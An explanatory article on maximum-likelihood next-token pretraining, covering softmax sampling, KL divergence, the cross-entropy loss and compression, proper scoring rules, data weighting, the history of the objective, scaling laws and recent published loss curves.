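# Maximum-likelihood pretraining and its role as the starting point for aligning language models

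## Language models, training stages and the measures used here

Maximum-likelihood pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model. Developers adjust the weights of a neural network until it gives high probability to each next piece of text in a very large corpus, most of it from the web. The resulting network, called the base model, can continue a news article, a recipe or a computer program, but it is not yet a reliable assistant. All later training is called post-training. Much of it aims at alignment, which means changing the model's behavior to match what its developers and users intend.

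### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. In practice, models predict tokens, which may be words, word fragments or symbols. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but other languages need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German example, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

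For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, or logit, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

probability of token i = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Jurafsky and Martin give an example of predicting the next word after "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

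To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network on the longer text to draw the next. If the first token is "all", then "the" has a probability of 0.77 at the next step. The program stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. Models that generate text this way, from left to right with each token conditional on all the earlier ones, are called autoregressive. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Researchers nearly always use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, because products of many small numbers are awkward to work with.

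Temperature changes the output distribution without changing the model's weights. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" in the four-word example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At τ = 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Low temperatures are useful because a real vocabulary contains many odd tokens. Each is very unlikely, but together they have enough probability that plain sampling produces strange sentences fairly often. Always taking the most probable token avoids this but produces generic and repetitive text.

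The exponential in the softmax is never zero, so a language model sampled at temperature 1 can in principle produce any string of tokens, though most strings are so improbable that nobody will ever see them.

### The stages of training

Training usually has four stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token of the corpus, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, does the same on a far smaller set of chosen instructions paired with good responses, but trains the network to predict only the response tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or another language model compare responses to the same request. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons, then train the language model further to make high-scoring responses more probable.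 The fourth stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

The relative sizes of the training stages have changed a good deal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives figures for several well-known recipes. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a small RLVR run on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek made RLVR central to its R1 model, but the reinforcement learning took only 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the base model. That share has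 grown since. In 2026, several developers also train specialist models from one fine-tuned model, then combine their skills in a final model by training it to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that it generates itself.

The effects of post-training are easiest to see by comparing a base model's output with a post-trained model's. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The continuation began with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, an online gambling law and the properties of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, added his dates in office and stopped. Both outputs contain the right name, but a base model's continuation sometimes doesn't answer the request at all. Jurafsky and Martin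 reproduce a case from early work with GPT models in which the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a small child. The model continued with a request to explain gravity to a small child, which is a good prediction if the prompt is part of a list of exercises.

Jurafsky and Martin use "preference alignment" only for the third stage, which aims to make the model more helpful and less harmful. In the wider sense of fitting a model's behaviour to the intentions of its developers and users, supervised fine-tuning also contributes to alignment, because it trains the model to follow instructions. This wider sense is hard to apply when those intentions conflict, as when a user asks how to embezzle money and the developer wants the model to refuse.

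### Prompt, policy and reward

The prompt x is the text the model receives, including any standing instructions the developer places before the user's words. The response y is the text the model generates. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. The reward r(x, y) is a number that rates the response, and it comes from a reward model or an automatic check. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward of its responses.

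Ordinary RLHF is simpler than the textbook reinforcement learning setting, which Lambert illustrates with a thermostat. The thermostat switches a heater on or off many times, the room's temperature responds to each action, and rewards arrive along the way. In ordinary RLHF, the model gives one response to a prompt from a fixed dataset and receives one reward for the whole response, which counts as a single action however long it is. Multi-turn conversations and tasks with many steps can restore some of the missing structure.

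The thermostat and the language model also start reinforcement learning with different policies, which matters more directly for alignment. The thermostat starts with a random policy and learns everything by trial and error, while the language model's policy already produces grammatical, informed and often useful text. To help preserve these abilities, the usual RLHF objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference policy. Calculating the penalty requires a measure of how far apart two policies are.

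### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

The measure comes from information theory and is based on surprisal. An outcome with probability p has a surprisal of −log p, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A certain outcome has a surprisal of 0 nats, an outcome with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.1 has 2.30.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution under its own probabilities:

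H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. The four-word example above has an entropy of 1.21 nats at temperature 1 and 0.93 nats at temperature 0.5. Four equally likely words would have an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 nats.

Cross-entropy uses two distributions. The outcomes come from p, but the surprisal comes from q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

When p is the distribution of real text and q is a language model, this is the quantity that pretraining lowers. It can never fall below H(p), because even a perfect model cannot remove the uncertainty in the text itself. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

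KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) )

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Exchanging p and q can change its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. For example, let p be a fair coin (0.5, 0.5) and q a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten (0.9, 0.1).

| In nats | Fair coin supplies the outcomes | Biased coin supplies the outcomes |
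|---|---|---|
| Entropy of that coin | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Cross-entropy, with surprisal from the other coin | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| KL divergence | KL(p‖q) = 0.511 | KL(q‖p) = 0.368 |

The two coins' probabilities differ most for tails, where the ratio is five to one. Tails comes up half the time when the fair coin supplies the outcomes but one time in ten when the biased coin does, so this difference counts for more in the first case. A stronger bias widens the gap between the two divergences. If the biased coin's probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the divergence is 2.76 nats with outcomes from the fair coin and 0.69 nats with outcomes from the biased one. As the biased coin's probability of tails approaches zero, the first divergence grows without limit, while the second never exceeds log 2, or 0.693.

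Suppose the fair coin is a target and the biased coin is a model in training. Forward KL, which averages over the target's outputs, is 0.511 here. It becomes large when the model rarely produces something the target often produces. Reverse KL, which averages over the model's outputs, is 0.368. It becomes large when the model often produces something the target rarely does. A model that drops half of the target's outputs may therefore have a very large forward KL but a modest reverse KL. Pretraining lowers a forward KL to the distribution of text, while the penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL to the reference policy.

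Coins have two outcomes, and a language model has infinitely many possible responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that nobody can in general compute the sum over all of them exactly. What makes the quantity manageable is the chain rule. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum over tokens, and averaging that sum gives

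KL(p‖q) = E [ Σₜ KL( p(·|cₜ) ‖ q(·|cₜ) ) ]

where cₜ is the prompt together with the first t − 1 tokens of the response, and E averages over responses sampled from p. In words, the KL between two models over whole responses is the expected sum of their KLs at each token, with the end marker counting as a token.

In a two-token response, for example, p might choose the first token, A or B, like the fair coin, and q like the biased one, which favours A. The two models then agree exactly after A, but after B p has probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and q has (0.5, 0.5). The first token contributes 0.511 nats to KL(p‖q). The second contributes 0.368, but only in the half of cases where p has produced B, so the total is 0.511 + 0.184, or 0.695 nats. For KL(q‖p), the first token contributes 0.368 and the second 0.511, but q produces B only one time in ten, so the total is 0.368 + 0.051, or 0.419 nats.

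The divergence therefore weights each context by how often the sampling model produces it. Two models can behave quite differently after a particular opening and still have a small divergence if the sampling model seldom produces that opening. The divergence also accumulates with length. An average of 0.01 nats per token would be hard to notice in any single word, but it comes to 5 nats over a 500-token response.

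### The influence of the base model

Researchers disagree about how much pretraining determines what the finished model can do. The paper *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, which Lambert quotes, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment. Lambert rejects the word "superficial" but keeps part of the idea. In his "elicitation" view, the base model determines most of the final model's potential, and post-training draws that potential out. He compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, with which a good team finds large gains over a season. His evidence includes OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed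 only the post-training.

That result is consistent with elicitation but does not establish it, since a higher score could come from drawing out an existing ability or adding a new one. Lambert himself expects the elicitation view to hold for light post-training and to fit less well where developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning, as the leading laboratories now do. The question also matters for alignment, because a base model learns to reproduce the falsehoods and malice in its corpus, and later training may remove that behaviour or only make it rare. This leaves open how far the distribution learned in pretraining determines the aligned model.

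## The next-token log-likelihood objective

Pretraining maximises the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its training corpus. Statisticians call this method maximum-likelihood estimation. From a family of possible models, it picks the one under which the observed data would have been most probable.

### From the probability of a text to a loss

Let a text consist of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T. The chain rule of probability writes its probability as a product of next-token probabilities:

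p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_T|x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The rule is exact for every distribution over texts, so predicting one token at a time does not in itself restrict what a model can represent. The context window does restrict it, because a network can read only a limited number of earlier tokens. Taking logarithms and adding up over every text in the corpus gives the objective:

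log-likelihood(θ) = Σ_texts Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The same formula covers supervised fine-tuning when a prompt precedes each text, so *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses pretraining and fine-tuning together.

Training software usually minimises its objective, so it flips the sign of the log-likelihood. It also divides by the number of tokens, and the resulting average is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four tokens of a short text.

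| Token | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.000 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.322 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 2.303 | 3.322 |
| Whole text | 0.01 | 4.605 | 6.644 |

The mean loss is 4.605/4, or 1.151 nats per token, and half of the total comes from the one token the model predicted badly. The perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, here 3.16. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) equivalently describes perplexity as the geometric average of the inverse probabilities, here 2, 4, 1.25 and 10. On average, the text was as hard to predict as a choice among 3.16 equally likely tokens.

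Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If another model split the same text into five tokens and also gave the whole a probability of 0.01, its mean loss would be 0.921 and its perplexity 2.51, although it predicted the text no better. Dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes avoids this. If the text has 16 bytes, both models have a loss of 6.644 bits over 16 bytes, or 0.415 bits per byte. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) likewise measures text size in UTF-8 bytes to compare 52 open models with different tokenizers.

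### Cross-entropy, forward KL and code length

Suppose the texts come from a distribution D. The expected loss per text is then the cross-entropy between D and the model. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) note in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that this equals H(D) + KL(D‖p_θ). The entropy H(D) doesn't depend on the weights, so any reduction in the expected loss is an equal reduction in the forward KL from the data to the model. Training can therefore reduce the KL divergence without estimating it. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can in general estimate this divergence, because it depends on the true probability of each text, which is unknown. Estimating the cross-entropy takes only samples of text and the model's probabilities. However, the loss alone isn't enough to work out how much room for improvement remains. A mean loss of 1.151 nats could consist of about 1.10 nats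 of entropy and 0.05 of divergence, or of about 0.50 and 0.65.

The loss in bits is also approximately the length of the text when compressed using the model's probabilities. Arithmetic coding turns a text into a single fraction between 0 and 1, and *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) describes it as the repeated narrowing of an interval. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the part for the actual token. It then divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. In the four-token example, the interval shrinks to a width of 0.5, then 0.125, 0.1 and finally 0.01. The final width is the product of the token probabilities, so identifying the interval takes about −log₂ 0.01, or 6.644, bits. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (2024) uses this identity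 to calculate the compressed length directly from a model's probabilities without running the encoder.

Real codes consist of whole bits and need a margin to avoid ambiguity, but Mazor and colleagues show that this adds at most 2 bits in total, however long the text is. The example therefore needs at most 8 bits, compared with 128 bits for the original 16 bytes.

The receiver needs the same model to restore the text, because it produces the same probabilities and hence the same intervals. Claude Shannon described this principle in 1951 in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, with people in place of networks. He had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and wrote down a dash for each correct guess and the true letter for each wrong one. The subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, so most of the record was dashes. An identical twin who would make the same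 guesses could rebuild the passage from that record.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) calls current language model training a maximum-compression objective. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) adds that a strict count of the compressed size should include the bits that encode the model's weights, since the receiver needs the model to decode the text. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, which is more than compressing a single book could save.

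A good predictor always yields a good compressor, but the converse needs an extra condition. Mazor and colleagues prove that a good compressor yields an equally good predictor if it is monotone, meaning that the compressed files sort in the same order as the original texts. Arithmetic coding has this property, but many other compressors lack it. Without it, the result fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. A text might open with the output of such a function and end with the input. A compressor can store the input and recompute the output, but low next-token loss requires predicting the text from left to right, so a model has to predict the input from the output, which is infeasible. In the worst cases that Mazor and colleagues construct, the excess loss of every efficient next-token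 predictor grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though a fast compressor reaches the entropy exactly.

### The gradient

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent: software computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. The first step of that calculation is short. If the scores at one position are u₁, u₂, … and the true next token is number k, the softmax gives

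loss = −log pₖ = −uₖ + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to uᵢ is pᵢ, and the derivative of the first term is −1 for the true token and 0 for every other token. The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target, which is 1 for the true token and 0 elsewhere.

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second token is the true one, the gradient of the loss with respect to their scores is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Gradient descent therefore raises the true token's score and lowers the other two, with the first falling more. A step of size one on the scores would change the probabilities to about (0.39, 0.50, 0.10). Actual training changes the weights that produce the scores, and in much smaller steps. If the first token had been the true one, the gradient would have been only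 (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), because the prediction was already fairly good.

No entry of this gradient can exceed 1 in absolute value. As a token's probability approaches zero, its loss grows without limit, but the size of the gradient with respect to its score only approaches 1.

The same prefix often occurs with different continuations, whose gradients partly cancel. If three tokens follow a prefix 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the model predicts exactly those probabilities, the average gradient at that prefix is zero. Pretraining therefore moves the predicted probabilities toward the observed frequencies, rather than putting all the probability on the most common token.

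### Training on true prefixes

At every position, the network's input is the preceding text from the corpus, regardless of what the model would have produced. If the corpus reads "So long and thanks for all the fish", the model has to predict "the" after "all" even if it gave "all" a low probability one step earlier. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Shannon did the same when he told his subject the correct letter after each wrong guess.

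Because the whole text is known in advance, the network can process all positions at once. A mask blocks information from later tokens, so each prediction depends only on earlier ones. One pass over a stretch of 2,048 tokens yields 2,048 predictions, each with its own loss and gradient. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) reports that training Pythia, a family of open research models, took 143,000 steps with 1,024 such stretches in each, which makes about 300 billion predictions. Ordinary RLHF, by comparison, supplies one reward for a whole response.

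The forward KL requires teacher forcing because it gives no weight to prefixes that never occur in the data. During generation, each sampled token becomes part of the next input, so after an odd token the prefix may be unlike anything in the corpus. The loss does not directly measure how the model continues from such a prefix.

### Why the logarithm

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the expected score is best only when the forecast equals the true distribution. Scoring a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome is strictly proper. The expected score falls short of the best possible by the KL divergence between the true distribution and the forecast, which is zero only when the two are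 equal.

Some natural alternatives lack this property. Suppose that after some prefix, token A follows 70% of the time and token B 30%. The table compares log loss with two other measures for different probabilities a model might give A.

| Probability given to A | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected squared error (lower is better) | Expected probability of the actual token (higher is better) |
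|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Log loss is lowest at 0.7, the true frequency. The last column, which Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score, is best at 1.0. A model trained on the linear score would learn to always produce A and never B.

Squared error, also called the Brier score, is strictly proper too, so propriety alone doesn't explain why the logarithmic score became the standard. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that is local, meaning it depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. The Brier score also needs the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes, which is impractical to compute for whole texts because there are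 so many possible ones.

Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by applying other rules to one token at a time, so that the possible outcomes are just the tokens in the vocabulary. They tried the Brier score and the spherical score, a related rule based on the angle between the predicted and true distributions, and reported that changing the loss alone improved translation and summarisation. For large models, they tested only instruction tuning, on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights, because pretraining was too expensive. The experiment therefore shows that log loss isn't the only workable choice, but not that another rule would be better for pretraining. There is more reason to change the rule for models that output continuous values instead of tokens, since their likelihood can be intractable. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses a different strictly proper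 rule for this reason.

### Limited data and limited capacity

Strict propriety concerns the expected score under the true distribution, but a developer has only a finite sample. Gneiting and Raftery's guarantee for fitted models is asymptotic, meaning that the best-scoring parameters approach the true ones as the number of observations grows. It also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution, which Chen and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory. Real training meets neither condition exactly, and gradient descent may not find the best weights.

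With a finite corpus and unlimited capacity, the best possible model is a lookup table. For each prefix, it gives every token the share of cases in which that token came next:

p(token | prefix) = count(prefix followed by token) / count(prefix)

This is a poor model of language. Izzo notes that a prefix of 20 or more tokens is unlikely to recur except in duplicated text, so the table usually assigns probability one to the only continuation it contains. It has no prediction for a new prefix.

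Earlier language models had this problem even with much shorter prefixes. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, and Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, give its maximum-likelihood estimate as the same ratio of counts. Any three-word sequence missing from the corpus gets a probability of zero. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the speech recogniser he and his colleagues built at IBM was therefore bound to make an error whenever a speaker used such a sequence. They smoothed the estimates by mixing the trigram frequencies with those of word pairs and single words, which worsened the fit to the training text but improved predictions on new text.

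Neural networks smooth less explicitly, because similar contexts share weights. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room", since the network learns similar internal representations for "cat" and "dog". Maximizing the log-likelihood of the first sentence does not require this. The ability to handle new text comes from the network's structure and the way it is fitted, not from the objective alone, which the table would also maximize.

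Izzo measured how far trained networks depart from the table, using roughly 84,000 prefixes of different lengths and frequencies from the Pythia training corpus. For 20% of the prefixes, the networks' next-token probabilities matched the table's almost perfectly, with the probability of any group of tokens differing by at most 0.0056. Agreement generally rose with model size and the amount of training, but the two still differed widely on a long tail of prefixes. A purely random sample would have consisted almost entirely of prefixes that occur once, so the 20% should not be read as a share of ordinary text.

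The departures are partly systematic, since separate training runs of the larger models with different random starts agreed with each other more closely than with the table. The final layer, which computes all the scores from a limited number of internal features, does not seem to be the cause. Izzo fitted the test frequencies with a layer restricted to 2,560 features, the number in the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, and it came much closer than any trained model did. Networks did particularly badly on some common prefixes with many possible continuations, where the table has plenty of data. A base model is therefore a systematic approximation to its corpus that is very close in some contexts and loose in others, and the average loss does not show this variation.

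### The cost of near-zero probabilities

Forward KL penalizes some errors much more than others. If a certain kind of text makes up a share d of the data and the model gives it probability m, it contributes d · log(d/m) to the divergence. For text that makes up one part in a thousand of the data, the contribution is 0.0007 nats if the model gives it half that probability, and 0.0069 nats if the model gives it a probability of one in a million. Each further tenfold decrease in m adds 0.0023 nats, without limit.

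The logarithmic score penalizes a model for ruling out rare outcomes far more heavily than the Brier or spherical score does. In an example from Shao and colleagues, the target distribution gives one label a probability of 0.901 and each of 99 others a probability of 0.001. If a model puts all its probability on the first label, its expected logarithmic score is minus infinity, compared with −0.778 for a perfect forecast. The Brier score is only slightly lower than for a perfect forecast, at 0.802 instead of 0.812, and the spherical score is 0.9010 instead of 0.9011. Critics consider the logarithm's sensitivity to tiny probabilities a fault. In pretraining, it means that a model cannot reach a low loss if it assigns zero probability to the rare parts of the corpus.

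The sensitivity also creates a difficulty for statistical theory, which Chen and colleagues illustrate with an event that has two outcomes. Suppose the rarer outcome has a probability of 1%. A sample of 100 observations then has a 37% chance of not including it, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate of its probability is zero and the forward KL is infinite. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so a language model's forward KL stays finite, but its loss on a rare kind of text can still be large.

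The loss heavily penalizes a model for giving very low probability to a token that occurs, but only slightly for giving a little probability to tokens that make no sense. Suppose a model is perfect except that it puts 1% of its probability at each step on senseless tokens. Every true token then has 99% of the probability it should have, so the loss rises by only 0.01 nats per token. Yet 99.3% of the 500-token texts sampled from the model would contain at least one senseless token. This asymmetry helps explain why plain sampling from a base model produces strange sentences. It also means that a well-fitted base model keeps some probability on nearly everything in its corpus, including abuse and nonsense.

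### The developer's choice of distribution

In these formulas, D stands for whatever the developer feeds into training. A corpus usually combines several sources, such as web pages, books and program code, and the objective is then a weighted sum of the losses on each:

loss(θ) = Σₖ wₖ · (expected loss on source k)

If the weights wₖ sum to one, the ideal model for this objective reproduces the mixture. The effect of the weights is clearest when the context doesn't identify the source. Suppose that after some prefix, token A follows 90% of the time in reference works and 20% of the time in forum posts, and that the prefix is equally common in both. With equal weights, the ideal probability of A is 0.55. If the developer gives reference works three times the weight of forum posts, it rises to 0.725. When the context does identify the source, the ideal probabilities are 0.9 for reference works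 and 0.2 for forum posts, whatever the weights. The weights still affect what a network of limited capacity learns, because a source with more weight contributes more to the gradient.

Filtering gives the removed text zero weight in the training objective. FineWeb-Edu, for example, contains 1.3 trillion tokens of educational web pages in English. According to Yuan and colleagues, the selection relied on annotations by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an already post-trained model. A base model trained on this collection therefore reflects an earlier model's judgement of what counts as educational.

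Training on a source four times has the same effect on the objective as giving it four times the weight. But the extra passes add no new text, so they also push the network towards memorizing the repeated passages. Synthetic text changes the target more directly. Yuan and colleagues use NextCoder, a set of 127,000 code samples written by GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A model trained on a corpus that includes such text learns partly to match the output of those two models.

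A strictly proper score thus guarantees only fidelity to the distribution of text that somebody assembled, even if that text is false or its writers behaved badly. Developers can choose the data partly to influence how the base model will act.

### A short history of the objective

Shannon wanted to measure the entropy of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. The estimate falls to 4.14 bits using the frequencies of single letters, 3.56 using pairs, and about 3.3 using triples. There were no reliable frequency tables for longer sequences, so he had a person guess each letter from the ones before it. He calculated from the number of guesses that the entropy was between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the previous 100 letters were known. He warned that the sampling error was considerable because the estimate was based on a hundred samples.

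In the 1970s, Jelinek's group at IBM brought the approach to speech recognition, where a system has to weigh how well candidate words match the sounds against how likely anyone is to say them. Jelinek credits IBM with the terms "language model" and "perplexity". Perplexity was a reply to rival groups, who rated a task's difficulty by its vocabulary size or the average number of words its grammar allowed next. In 1977, Jelinek and three colleagues compared several tasks. Two had vocabularies of about 1,000 words but perplexities of 21.11 and 6.41, so the first was much harder to predict.

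In 1992, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM also returned to Shannon's question in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*. They replaced the human subject with a word trigram model and measured its cross-entropy on a balanced sample of English at 1.75 bits per character. This is an upper bound on the entropy of the text because a model's cross-entropy cannot fall below that entropy. They proposed it as the first in a series of upper bounds, which would fall as models improved.

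In 2003, Bengio and colleagues replaced the tables of counts with a neural network. It represented each word in a vocabulary of about 17,000 with 30 to 100 learned numbers, and training adjusted these numbers and the network's other parameters together to raise the log-likelihood. The network beat the best trigram models on two corpora, and averaging its predictions with a trigram model's improved the results further.

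OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, kept the objective but changed the network to a transformer, the architecture nearly all large language models now use. The study notes *GPT* give the model's objective as a sum of log-probabilities, each conditional on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and its corpus as more than 7,000 unpublished books. The model had 117 million weights and read up to 512 tokens at a time. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and a window of 2,048 tokens, and its pretraining still maximised the log-likelihood of the next token.

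## What the pretraining loss says about a model's abilities

Pretraining loss falls predictably as developers enlarge the network and its corpus. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI fitted formulas to this decline, and developers have since used such formulas, called scaling laws, to predict the loss of a large training run from a series of small ones. Before training a new base model, a developer can therefore estimate fairly well how accurately it will predict text, but its abilities are much harder to foresee. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how much developers can infer about those abilities from the loss.

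### Scaling laws and the floor under the loss

The usual formula adds three terms:

loss = L₀ + A/Nᵃ + B/Mᵇ

N is the number of weights and M the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as N grows and the third as M grows, while L₀, the irreducible term, stays the same. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs and obtained L₀ = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token. With these values, doubling the number of weights reduces the second term by 21%, and doubling the number of tokens reduces the third by 18%.

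DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99 nats, so most of the avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. With roughly the same amount of computing, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is lower, at 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats, and Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on most benchmarks.

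The irreducible term is the loss that a model would approach with unlimited weights and text. It includes the entropy of the text and may also include some loss that the training method can never remove. No training run comes close to this loss, so researchers infer it from a curve fitted to much higher losses, and small changes in the fit can change the estimate considerably. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to data points recovered from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and obtained 1.82 instead of 1.69. On their fit, Chinchilla's avoidable loss is 0.16 nats rather than 0.25. These values apply only to one corpus, tokenizer and training method.

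### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Developers rarely disclose these numbers because they help competitors. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 models. OpenAI measured them all on the same set of code from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. The German news site KIberblick, in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), lists the main values with the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The third column below converts each loss to the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the actual tokens.

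| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual token | Abilities that arrived with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| A model from 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |

These small differences in loss add up over a passage because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token makes an average 100-token passage about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times more probable.

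Pachocki prefers the loss to benchmarks because models soon reach the top score on any set of tasks, while the loss has remained the same measure for years. He also argues that lower losses have reliably preceded new abilities. According to KIberblick, when OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects further major abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know which ones and suspects that nobody may be testing for them today.

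Such a link is plausible because brackets and common names in program code are easy to predict, so a model that already has a low loss can lower it further mainly on tokens that depend on what the program does. But the historical evidence is a series from one company, OpenAI, whose post-training methods and computing power changed over the same years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The curve can support a warning that new abilities are likely below 0.70, but it can't predict which ones.

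The loss has also begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain, who work at the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in a broad index of benchmark results. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

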